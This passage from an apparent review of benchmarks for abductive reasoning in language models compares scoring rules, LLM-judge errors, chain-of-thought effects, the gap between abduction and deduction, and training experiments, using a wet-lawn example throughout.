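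Studies of judges in other fields also find that they are more often too strict than too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared verdicts with human ratings on 624 answers to factual questions. Judging by the reference alone was too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the reference was incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge was too strict in 10.8 per cent of cases, for example when an answer was consistent with the reference but less specific, and too lenient in 0.9 per cent, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at about 62 per cent, while people put it at 72. Abductive questions usually have more acceptable answers than factual or legal ones, so judges are likely to be too strict more often on them.

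Judges can also err by relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference, a failure that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates. Their verdicts may also depend on the order in which they read the two answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a method that reduces this effect by prompting a judge twice with the answers in different orders, allowing partial credit and averaging the two scores. AbductionBench instead uses a single yes-or-no verdict.

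Salimi and colleagues read random samples of their judge's verdicts and revised its instructions accordingly. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the judge systematically or report full statistics on its agreement with people. Word-overlap scores would not have been a good substitute. In the 2019 study, crowdworkers accepted the human-written explanations 96 per cent of the time, but those explanations scored only 8 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference texts.

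Medical diagnosis allows a fairer comparison of choosing and writing explanations, because a different disease is usually a wrong answer rather than another good one. In the survey, GPT-5.4's top three diagnoses included the right one in 98.7 per cent of cases when it ranked a given list, and in 63.0 per cent when it had to name the diseases itself. Part of the gap arises because a short list makes the right answer harder to leave out. But the gap is better evidence than ART provides that models find it harder to think of hypotheses than to rank them.

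### When written reasoning helps

On ART's multiple-choice problems, using a chain of thought changed the scores of three of the four larger models by two points or less, but Qwen-3.5-4B gained 16 points. Some small models also gained a lot on tasks where the answer follows from a chain of findings. For example, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 23.3 to 42.7 per cent on the diagnoses in MedCaseReasoning.

On UNcommonsense, by contrast, seven of the eight models did worse with a chain of thought and the other did no better. GPT-5.6-Luna also fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent on Matter to Mechanism. These drops are stronger evidence than the UniADILR scores that written reasoning hurts open-ended hypothesis generation. The evidence is mixed, though, because five of the eight models improved on LLM4BioHypoGen, which is just as open-ended. Scores may have fallen where they did because a model that thinks longer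 moves past the obvious explanation to a less common one. The judge would mark down the less common explanation whenever the reference is the obvious one, even if the less common one is good.

Longer chains were less accurate. On short problems, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time with two steps and 53.1 per cent with eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 74.2 per cent at six steps to 47.9 at twelve. Very short chains could also be inaccurate. Gemma-4-31B scored 18.4 per cent with one step and 78.6 with six. Models also write more when a problem is hard, so longer reasoning may not cause the errors. Salimi and colleagues found a similar decline within groups of problems of similar length, but those problems could still differ in difficulty. A better test would make a model write chains of different lengths for the same problem.

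They also had gpt-oss-120b split each chain into steps and rate it on 13 features. These are the averages for correct and incorrect answers from Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Feature of the written reasoning | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that help reach the right answer | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Share of steps that consider the right answer | 0.36 | 0.16 |
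| Share of the observations used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| How fully it compares the candidates | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Reasons from evidence to explanation, not the reverse | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The largest differences are partly circular, because the judge knew the right answer when it rated those two features. The differences in evidence used and candidates compared are smaller but more informative. In the last row, models that guessed an explanation and then checked it against the evidence did as well as those that worked up from the evidence. This fits Peirce's schema, where the hypothesis appears before the conclusion. Chains that led to wrong answers also contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps.

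The written reasoning sometimes has little connection to the answer. On the department store murder, GPT-5.6-Luna called Justin Tanner a likely suspect and then answered Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting rooms before 10:25. In another mystery, Gemini-3.8-Flash was considering only the wrong suspect when its reasoning ended, but it gave the right answer. Some of the printed chains also have headings such as "Analyzing the timeline" and read like summaries of longer reasoning. If they are summaries, their length is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned.

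### Evidence in instalments and on request

A good abductive reasoner revises its explanation when new facts favor another one. Salimi and colleagues adapted AthenaBench, a cybersecurity dataset, to test whether models do this. In each case, the model has to name the group behind a series of attacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn.

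In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. By the reported figures, 326 runs began with a wrong answer, and only 7 of them ended with the right one. Two other runs went from right to wrong. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its runs but never found the right group.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. The results also fit a simpler account, that the models lack the information about the right group to recognize it from any amount of evidence. Running the same cases with all the evidence at once would help to decide between the two. If accuracy rose well above the 20 per cent that models averaged at the last turn, anchoring would be the better explanation. The models also ran with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, and they might revise more if they could reason between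 turns.

When models had to ask for the evidence, most scores were low:

| Dataset | Task | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VivaBench | diagnose a patient, as in an oral exam | 34.2% | 58.0% |
| DDXPlus | choose a diagnosis after questioning a patient | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| MedQDx | diagnose a patient by asking questions | 28.8% | 40.0% |
| Med-Inquire | diagnose a patient by gathering findings | 17.5% | 44.0% |
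| Cloud-OpsBench | find the fault in a cloud computing system | 2.8% | 10.0% |

The judge rated the first question relevant to the right answer in 35 per cent of runs. Those runs ended correctly 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the rest. A model that understands the case will tend to both ask a good first question and reach the right diagnosis, so this doesn't show that the first produces the second. The share of relevant questions also fell as the runs went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Part of the decline comes from easier cases ending early, which leaves harder ones in the later steps.

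Some of the difficulty may come from the test setup. In three of the medical datasets, another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the patient or examiner. In DDXPlus, a keyword search looks up the patient's recorded answers, so a sensible but unexpectedly worded question might get an unhelpful reply. That could be why Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, did best on DDXPlus while Gemini-3.8-Flash got 22 per cent.

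### Fifty problems and eight models

With 50 problems per dataset, differences of a few points mean little. If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, its score can easily land 8 points higher or lower by chance, and at 50 per cent the margin is about 14 points. The gap between GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash on ART's multiple-choice problems, 88 against 94 per cent, is only three stories. Asking each question three times doesn't solve this, because the stories stay the same. The standard deviations that Salimi and colleagues report reflect only variation among the three rounds. This problem doesn't undermine the large effects, such as the gap between choosing and writing on ART, or results that pool hundreds of runs.

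None of the eight models is from Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google had released more capable models by November 2026. Four of the eight are small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines, and these lower the averages on most datasets. Most of the low scores on diagnosis and fault-finding therefore probably understate what the best current models can do.

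## How each test would score the same plausible answer

Suppose a model receives the rule "if it rained, the grass is wet" and the observation "the grass is wet", and answers "it rained". This is a reasonable hypothesis but an invalid deduction, so it could earn full marks or none, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

### One answer, eight scoring rules

The table puts the lawn problem into the format of each test. The last column shows how each test would score another reasonable answer, "the sprinkler was on", if the test's designers did not list it.

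| Test | Given | Question | What counts as correct | "The sprinkler was on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyVal, ContextHub | the rule; "the grass is wet" is true | Is "it rained" True, False or N/A? | N/A | impossible to give |
| Keio abduction task | all lawns that got rain are wet; this lawn is wet | Is the best explanation rain, no rain or neither? | rain | impossible to give |
| ProofWriter | the rule | Which single facts would make "the grass is wet" provable? | the complete list, here only "it rained" | wrong, because no rule leads from it to wet grass |
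| AbductionRules | the rule and some facts | Which fact explains the wet grass? | the one reference fact | wrong, even if a second rule makes it work |
| InAbHyD | the rule and the observation | Which hypotheses explain all the observations? | any that do, with more marks for those that explain more | earns marks if the rules connect it to every observation |
| ABD | several lawns; the rule, with exceptions | Which lawns are exceptional? | any description that makes the rule hold, the fewer exceptions the better | no marks as an explanation, because the question is about exceptions |
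| ART, choosing | a story's beginning and ending; two explanations | Which is more plausible? | the one that a crowdworker wrote as plausible | impossible to give |
| ART, writing, with an LLM judge | a story's beginning and ending | What happened in between? | the same cause as in the reference | 0 |

In DyVal and ContextHub, answering "it rained" amounts to choosing True instead of N/A, so it is wrong. In the Keio abduction task, Abe and colleagues count the same answer as right. Their deduction task uses the same two sentences, but the right answer is "neither".

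The answer is also correct in ProofWriter, but only if the theory contains no other rule about wet grass. If we add "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet", the reference list has two facts, so "it rained" alone fails exact match, even though it explains the wet grass as well as before.

In InAbHyD, "it rained" gets a quality of 1. With only one observation, "the grass is wet" also scores 1, because restating the observation explains one thing with one hypothesis. "It rained" scores higher than a restatement when it explains more than one observation. If the street is wet too, and rain would also have wetted it, "it rained" still scores 1, while restating both observations scores 0.5. Combining "the sprinkler was on" with "the street is wet" also scores 0.5.

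A wet lawn breaks no rule, so there is nothing to explain in ABD. The nearest equivalent of the model's answer is the description "rain fell on it", which is valid but marks exceptions where none are needed.

Suppose an ART story begins with Mia going to bed while the lawn is dry and ends with wet grass in the morning, and one of the two explanations is that it rained overnight. Rain is clearly right if the other explanation is that Mia painted the fence. But if the other is that the sprinkler ran all night, the label depends on which sentence a crowdworker wrote as the plausible one. The likelier explanation depends on how often it rains and the sprinkler runs, which aren't in the story.

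An LLM judge gives "it rained" a 1 if the reference answer is rain and a 0 if it is the sprinkler. It gives "it rained or the sprinkler was on" a 0 in both cases, because that answer doesn't identify a single cause. But if rain and the sprinkler are the only possible causes, this second answer is the only one a reasoner can prove.

### When the grass is not wet

If the observation changes to "the grass is not wet", the right answers change as follows:

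| Test | Grass is wet | Grass is not wet |
|---|---|---|
| DyVal, ContextHub | N/A | "it rained" is False |
| Keio deduction task | neither | it did not rain |
| Keio abduction task | it rained | neither |
| ProofWriter | it rained | None |
| InAbHyD | it rained | no explanation except the observation itself |
| ABD | no exception | the lawn is an exception, if rain fell on it |
| ART | depends on the rival | depends on the rival |

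Only DyVal, ContextHub and the Keio deduction task now require a conclusion about the rain that is certain. That conclusion comes from backward deduction and doesn't explain the dry grass, so the correct answer is "neither" in the Keio abduction task and "None" in ProofWriter. ABD requires both the deduction that a lawn that stayed dry despite the rain is an exception and a hypothesis about exceptional lawns in general.

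In ART, the ending would be a dry lawn in the morning. A reader would choose "the storm passed by" over "it rained all night", relying on the unstated rule that a night of rain leaves a lawn wet. The rule has exceptions, since a warm wind can dry a lawn by breakfast.

### Why one "abduction" score misleads

A model that always deduces strictly would answer "N/A" for the wet lawn and "False" for the dry one. A model that always looks for an explanation would answer "it rained" and "neither". The first would get everything right in DyVal and nothing right in the Keio abduction task, and the second would do the reverse. Averaged over the two tests, both models would score 50 per cent, although they disagree on every question. Adding another test of either kind would put one of them ahead.

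In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues average accuracy, exact match and judges' verdicts into one figure per model, which makes the models hard to compare. Among direct answers, the decision system Jev has the highest average, 62.0 per cent, ahead of Gemini-3.8-Flash at 60.0. But Jev took only the six single-choice tests, and the four larger language models all scored higher on those, averaging between 64.7 and 74.5. The overall average also hides large reversals between tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash beat GPT-5.6-Luna by 29 points on UniADILR, which is scored by exact match, but lost by 17 on Matter to Mechanism, which is scored by a judge.

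ART alone produces four different averages in AbductionBench:

| What the model does | Scoring rule | Average |
|---|---|---|
| chooses one explanation | accuracy | 84.5% |
| may choose several | F1 | 82.8% |
| may choose several | exact match of the whole set | 75.0% |
| writes an explanation | LLM judge | 38.2% |

A model that chose both rain and the sprinkler would score 0 by exact match and 0.67 by F1 if only one is labeled correct. Across the selection tests, every model was less accurate when allowed to choose several answers, with an average drop of 10.6 points.

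The ranking of models on a single task can depend on the scoring rule. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations for ART stories were closest to the human-written ones on all three similarity measures, but GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B won more comparisons against the human-written explanations. On UNcommonsense, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest similarity score, but it won 54.5 per cent of comparisons with crowdworkers' explanations, while GPT-5.4 won 84.0 per cent.

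Training can turn these differences into errors. A model rewarded for answering N/A about every wet lawn may also learn to reject rain as an explanation. DyVal's prompt states its rule, so a model could learn to apply the rule only when the prompt includes it. But if a training set mixes both kinds of problem under the name "abduction" and leaves the rule out, it will contain contradictory answers about the same lawn. A judge that gives 0 for hedging instead encourages a model to name the most common cause with full confidence.

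### Counting how many explanations a model finds

One remedy is to accept a set of hypotheses. Of the 25 published test formats that Salimi and colleagues compare, only four give credit for finding several competing explanations: ProofWriter, HypoSpace, GEAR and the diagnosis test DDXPlus.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, use problems for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the observations. A model usually makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses on the list, and gets three scores:

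- **Validity:** the share of proposals that fit the observations.
- **Uniqueness:** the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- **Recovery:** the share of the listed hypotheses that the model found.

Suppose the theory contains the rain and sprinkler rules, and the list consists of rain alone, the sprinkler alone, and both. Three models with three proposals each would score:

| Proposals | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery |
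|---|---|---|---|
| rain; rain; rain | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| rain; sprinkler; clouds | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| rain; sprinkler; both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"It rained" is therefore never wrong, but a model that offers no other explanation scores badly. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in strong models of 2025. In one task, a model sees which parts of a network respond when someone disturbs another part, and proposes diagrams of cause and effect. When there were 160 valid diagrams, every diagram that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed was valid, but the models found only 71, 72 and 58 per cent of them, respectively. On smaller networks, with up to six parts, they found at least 99 per cent.

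Extra attempts may not help a model find a hypothesis it rarely proposes. If a model proposes a hypothesis with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A model that proposes the sprinkler 1 per cent of the time has a 3 per cent chance of mentioning it in three attempts, and needs 69 attempts for a 50 per cent chance. In a task about genes, tripling the number of attempts did not reliably improve recovery.

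The hypotheses that models missed were often the complicated ones. In one experiment on the gene task, GPT-5 found 61.2 per cent of the simple formulas and none of the complex ones. A preference for short hypotheses, which helps in InAbHyD, hurts on this task. Chen and colleagues prompted for each level of complexity in turn, which raised Grok-4's recovery of complex formulas from 0 to 17.2 per cent but lowered GPT-5's total recovery by 7.7 points.

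HypoSpace needs a complete list of valid hypotheses, which nobody could write for Mia's lawn. It also weights all valid hypotheses equally, so "both" counts as much as "rain" even though "both" can't be more probable than "rain".

### Scoring hypotheses by what they predict

GEAR does without the list. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, treat a hypothesis as a function that predicts what someone would find in various places, and compare hypotheses by their predictions. For the lawn, assuming that the sprinkler doesn't reach the street, the predictions might be:

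| Hypothesis | Grass | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| it rained | wet | wet | cloudy |
| the sprinkler was on | wet | dry | no prediction |

Both hypotheses are *consistent* because they predict the wet grass. *Generalizability* is the share of places for which a hypothesis makes a prediction, so it is 3/3 for rain and 2/3 for the sprinkler. GEAR measures *diversity* with two scores. The γ score is the average number of different predictions per place, which is 4/3 here. The β score measures how little two hypotheses overlap. Rain and the sprinkler share one of four different predictions, so β is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

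If the model adds "someone used a hose", which predicts the same things as the sprinkler, γ stays at 4/3 and β, now averaged over three pairs, falls to 0.5. The hose is a different cause, but GEAR can't distinguish it from the sprinkler unless the list of places includes one where their predictions differ, such as the tap.

He and colleagues applied this method to 1,500 puzzles, such as finding a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Nine models kept proposing programs until they had produced three bad ones, meaning programs that did not run, contradicted an observation or mostly repeated earlier predictions. Of 50,340 proposals, 17,835 (35 per cent) fitted the observations.

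He and colleagues conclude that scoring by a single reference answer marks about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses wrong. They tested this by checking consistent hypotheses against examples the models had not seen. But a hypothesis that fails on one of those examples is false, even if it was reasonable beforehand. If Mia later learns that the night was clear, "it rained" was a reasonable guess but still wrong. Scoring by a reference answer measures whether the guess was true, whereas GEAR measures whether it was reasonable when the model made it.

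GEAR's scores can also be used to train models without reference answers, though the balance between the scores matters. When He and colleagues trained the small model NextCoder-7B on an equal mix of preferences for correct format, consistency, and broad and diverse predictions, its share of consistent hypotheses rose from 1.3 to 2.8 per cent, but its β score fell from 0.140 to 0.078. A mix that shifted toward whatever the model was learning fastest raised both, to 3.0 per cent and 0.182 respectively.

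GEAR takes a lot of work to set up outside such puzzles. It needs hypotheses that a computer can run and a shared set of cases to run them on, which was 14,101 lists for the list puzzles. For ordinary language, another system would have to work out what "it rained" predicts about the street and decide whether two predictions mean the same thing, and He and colleagues expect that system's results to vary from run to run. GEAR also does not measure how likely a hypothesis is. "An elephant sprayed the lawn" is consistent with wet grass, and it would raise the diversity score if the places include a flower bed where only this hypothesis predicts footprints.

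### Scoring stated probabilities

Another remedy is to have the model state how probable its hypothesis is. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable score for weather forecasts in 1950. If a model gives rain a probability of p, its penalty is (1 − p)² if it did rain and p² if it did not. Suppose the true chance of rain, given the wet grass, is 0.68:

| Stated probability | Penalty if it rained | Penalty if it did not | Average penalty |
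|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

A model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward accurate confidence, because "it rained" is the best answer whether the probability of rain is 0.68 or 0.99.

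A probability is hard to score when the story is invented, because there is no fact about whether it rained. A test's designers could state how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, but then the right probability follows from Bayes' theorem, and the test measures calculation. They could instead collect real cases in which someone later established the cause, such as confirmed diagnoses, but they would need many. Among 50 cases to which a model correctly gives a probability of 0.68, the share that turn out true can be 13 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

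A third possibility is to use people's votes, as ChaosNLI does. These are expensive to collect, and they show only whether a model is as uncertain as people are, not whether it is right.

Scoring probabilities also requires a fixed set of statements to assign them to. If the designers supply the candidates, the test measures how well the model chooses among explanations, and no longer how well it generates them. If the model supplies its own, it has to reserve some probability for causes it has not thought of, and someone has to decide whether it named the real cause.

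Few abduction tests score probabilities. Of the 25 formats in Salimi and colleagues' comparison, only MolQuest, a benchmark for working out chemical structures, scores a model's stated confidence. Jev returns a probability for every option, but its score in AbductionBench depends only on the option it chose.

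## Why models score lower on abduction than on deduction

GPT-4 did worse on DyVal's abductive problems than on its deductive ones, and all four models in the Keio experiment showed the same gap. Abe and colleagues expected people to show the opposite pattern, because abduction is the more ordinary inference, but they have not tested people. Abductive and deductive tests can differ in many ways besides the direction of inference, so explaining the gap first requires knowing how general it is.

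### How large the gap is

*Wiring the 'Why'*, the April 2026 survey by Salimi and colleagues, has the broadest comparison. It collects accuracy figures from three earlier studies that tested models on more than one kind of inference. Median accuracy was 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.50 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. Salimi and colleagues also paired abductive and deductive scores for the same model and method. In most pairs, the abductive score was below 50 per cent and the deductive score was much higher. They suggest that abduction requires abilities that deductive tests don't exercise, such as generating hypotheses and judging their plausibility.

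The three studies are by Sheng and colleagues, who built UniADILR, by Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, who tested models on fact-checking, and by Xu and colleagues, who also built NeuLR. Their tests of abduction and deduction compare as follows:

| Study | Abductive tests | Deductive tests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | abductive parts of UniADILR | deductive parts of UniADILR | T5, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
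| Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues | claims from three fact-checking datasets | other claims from the same three datasets | Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Xu and colleagues | ART (choosing and writing), AbductionRules, ProofWriter's missing facts | five datasets, including RuleTaker and FOLIO | Llama 3.1, Mistral, Claude 3.5, GPT-4 |

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues offer the most closely matched comparison, because their abductive and deductive claims come from the same sources. The models they tested made more errors on the abductive claims. But the models had to judge whether evidence supports a claim, not infer what would explain an observation.

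The tests that Xu and colleagues used are the least comparable. RuleTaker asks whether a statement is true or false, so guessing is right half the time, whereas guessing almost never produces the missing fact in ProofWriter. A model that works out 60 per cent of the answers in each test and guesses the rest would score about 80 per cent on RuleTaker and about 60 per cent on ProofWriter. The answer format alone would cause that 20-point difference, which is more than half of the 37-point gap between the medians.

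The pool also includes models fine-tuned on one kind of inference and tested on another, which may account for some of the near-zero abductive scores. Salimi and colleagues warn that few experiments test the same models under the same conditions on all three kinds of inference. Although their figures are good evidence that the published scores differ, they provide only weak evidence about the cause.

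### Reasoning models on exam questions

The pooled studies contain no reasoning models, and the tests that do include them give a different picture. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, collected 6,235 questions from exams such as the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, and the Chinese civil service examination. A language model proposed a reasoning type for each question and three annotators checked it. They labeled 961 questions abductive and 3,681 deductive. Six of the seven reasoning models did better on the abductive ones:

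| Model | Abductive | Deductive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.95% | 72.57% | +13.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.67% | 74.70% | +13.0 |
| Grok 3 | 84.50% | 73.74% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.94% | 77.62% | +9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.68% | 77.21% | +5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.10% | 77.36% | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.32% | 78.16% | −0.8 |

These questions supply the possible answers, so they test whether a model can choose an answer, not whether it can generate one. The deductive questions may also come in harder formats. The three models with the largest differences had the three lowest scores on syllogisms, between 52 and 57 per cent. But the benchmark has only 308 syllogisms, so scoring 20 points lower on them would reduce the deductive average by less than 2 points.

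Liu and colleagues also built a harder subset from questions that a smaller model got wrong. Abductive questions make up 32 per cent of this subset, compared with 15 per cent of the whole benchmark. Most abductive exam questions therefore seem to be easy for models, and a minority very hard.

In *ARCHE* (2025), where models extract the chain of reasoning behind a text, only some models scored lower on abduction than on deduction. GPT-4o scored 56.9 per cent on abductive steps and 63.4 per cent on deductive ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking scored 72.5 per cent on abductive steps and 56.9 per cent on deductive ones. GPT-4o's scores may be too high, because a format check removed many of its malformed answers.

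AbductionBench tests newer models but doesn't test deduction. The Keio experiment is still the clearest evidence of a gap between the two, though its models date from 2023 and 2024. Any explanation has to account for why models score much lower on abduction in some tests and higher in others.

### Using a rule backward

To explain wet grass by rain, a model has to reason from the consequent of a rule to its antecedent. Zhu and colleagues linked GPT-4's weak abductive scores on DyVal to the "reversal curse", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*.

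Researchers trained models on facts about invented celebrities, so that no model could have seen the facts before. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Models trained on one order could not answer questions in the other. Given a description, models trained with the name first were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

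The gap seems to come partly from how models are trained. Most learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that names Daphne Barrington and then her film teaches a model to get from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which trains this way, with GLM, which trains by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80 per cent right and Llama got none right. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

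In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed, with chosen strings such as names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

All these experiments test facts that a model has to recall from training. But in DyVal and the Keio experiment, the rule is in the prompt, so the model can look up either part of it, just as it could name the director if the prompt contained the sentence about Daphne Barrington.

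The logic also differs. "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" implies "the director of the film is Daphne Barrington", so a model that can't reverse the sentence misses a valid inference. But "if it rained, the grass is wet" doesn't imply "if the grass is wet, it rained". GPT-4's answers in the Keio experiment are consistent with the opposite mistake, reversing rules too readily. The small models that Kean and Boix-Adsera tested almost always distinguished "if P then Q" from "if Q then P".

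The reversal curse is more relevant when a model has to supply the rule itself. A diagnostic question gives the symptoms and asks for the disease. If a model has mostly read sentences that go from a disease to its symptoms, it may fail to name the right disease, even though it would pick it from a list. This could partly explain why GPT-5.4 diagnosed patients much better when given a list of possible diseases. Nobody has tested this explanation, and medical texts often go from symptoms to diseases as well.

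### When nothing follows

The correct answer is N/A for many abductive problems in DyVal and ContextHub, and "neither" for half of the Keio problems. A model can fail these problems by guessing when nothing follows, and it can fail the others by answering N/A when something does follow.

There is evidence for both habits. The Keio models mostly failed to answer "neither", although Llama-3-70B improved greatly with examples. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026), which trained a small Google model, Flan-T5-large, on logic problems, suggests that "Unknown" may be the hardest label because the premises neither prove nor refute the statement. It also mentions language models' general tendency to make up an answer instead of saying they don't know. To address the problem, it put the premises into a compact logical notation, alone or alongside the English, and the combination did best on problems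 labeled "Unknown". But training on the notation may only have made the model more likely to answer "Unknown", which would raise its score on this label without improving its reasoning.

GPT-4o often answered N/A in ContextHub without using all the information. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes an "Unknown" that is correct, because neither the statement nor its negation follows, from one that only reflects the model's uncertainty. It also describes a check that can expose some cases of the second kind. If a statement is True, its negation must be False, and vice versa. Suppose a model is told that the grass is dry and answers N/A when asked whether it rained. If it then answers True to "it did not rain", the N/A was a mistake. The check doesn't help if the model answers N/A both times.

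These habits can create a gap between deduction and abduction in a model that reasons equally well in both directions. In ContextHub's easiest problems, N/A is the answer to half of the deductive templates and two thirds of the abductive ones:

| Model | Deductive score | Abductive score |
|---|---|---|
| reasons perfectly but never answers N/A | 50% | 33% |
| always answers N/A | 50% | 67% |

The model that never answers N/A seems 17 points worse at abduction than at deduction, and the one that always answers N/A seems 17 points better. How often models answer N/A could therefore explain some of the DyVal gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

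The Keio experiment avoids the problem because "neither" is the correct answer equally often in both tasks. When given examples, GPT-4 failed on questions whose answer was "neither" only in abduction, so a general tendency to avoid that answer does not explain its errors.

### Searching among several causes

Wet grass can have several causes, and a model may need to consider them all to explain it. In the worst case, this search makes abduction much harder than deduction, but most tests are too small for that to matter.

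A search is hard when many rules apply at each step, whether it runs forward from the facts or backward from the conclusion. Suppose that every fact is the antecedent of five rules and every conclusion is the consequent of only one. A model that starts from a fact and applies three rules in a row has 5³ = 125 chains to explore, while a model that starts from the conclusion has one. When there are many causes and few effects, the forward search is easier. *Beyond 'Aha!'* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in its training puzzles, which include misleading rules that greatly enlarge the forward search but barely affect the backward one.

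In deduction, a solver can stop after finding one proof, but in abduction, a solver that needs the best explanation, or all of them, has to keep looking after finding one that works. ProofWriter's abduction task, for example, requires every explanation.

The difficulty of searching for hypotheses can't explain the Keio result, because those problems offer only one statement and its negation, and GPT-4 still scored 30 points lower on abduction than on deduction when given no examples. The exam questions also supply the options, and most models did better on the abductive ones. If search matters, it should matter most when models have to write their own hypotheses. Models do worse at naming a diagnosis than at choosing one, which is consistent with this, but failing to recall the disease could also explain the drop.

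Arthur offers indirect evidence that difficult abductions take more work. People and seven reasoning models chose between explanations for 160 ART stories. The models wrote more reasoning on the stories that took people longer, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55 after adjusting for text length. Greater reasoning effort also improved accuracy on the hardest third of the stories.

Arthur argues that this reflects a real search over what each hypothesis would explain, because an ART story has no formal feature that marks it as hard. Syllogisms do have such features, so a model could learn to write more about the harder forms without searching more. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also showed a correlation of 0.20, and its difference from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance.

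### Whether practice closes the gap

If models score lower on abduction because they have had less training on it, then training them on abductive problems should raise their scores. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 is consistent with this, although the problems they used require backward deduction.

*CEDAR-GRPO*, from August 2026 and by a group that overlaps with the survey's, is a broader experiment. It uses reinforcement learning on 2,400 problems from seven datasets. Some problems ask the model to judge or choose an explanation, while others ask for a missing fact or a hidden rule. The model writes four answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the average of the four more likely. Each answer's score is the mean of three parts:

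- **Correctness:** 1 if a program confirms the final answer and 0 otherwise.
- **Coverage:** the share of the details in the problem that the written reasoning addresses.
- **Direction:** 1 if the reasoning goes from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

An LLM judge scores coverage and direction. The researchers trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. Every model improved on every task. The average gain was 7.4 points over the untrained models and 2.7 points over models trained with the correctness score alone.

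These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent. The last column comes from a control experiment that used the same method, with the correctness score alone, on deductive and general reasoning problems:

| Task | Untrained | Abductive data, correctness only | Abductive data, full score | General data, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART (choose an explanation) | 65.3 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
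| NeuLR (name a missing fact) | 35.0 | 38.8 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
| MuSR (find the murderer) | 20.4 | 41.6 | 48.4 | 19.2 |
| MuSR (a non-abductive story task) | 19.2 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| StrategyQA (general reasoning) | 38.3 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 37.3 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 43.9 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 43.1 |

Training on the abductive data clearly helped, but the gains were not concentrated on abduction. Qwen3-4B improved by an average of 7.2 points on the four non-abductive control tasks and 6.3 points on the two abductive tasks, ART and NeuLR. Llama 3.1 8B gained more on the abductive tasks, 4.9 points against 2.7 on the controls. The training seems to have improved reasoning in general, at least for some models.

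The researchers see the control experiment as evidence that the gains came specifically from abductive data. However, the general data did not improve scores on StrategyQA or the non-abductive MuSR task either. Data that doesn't improve even general reasoning is a poor control, because it may have been too hard, too easy or badly matched to the test formats.

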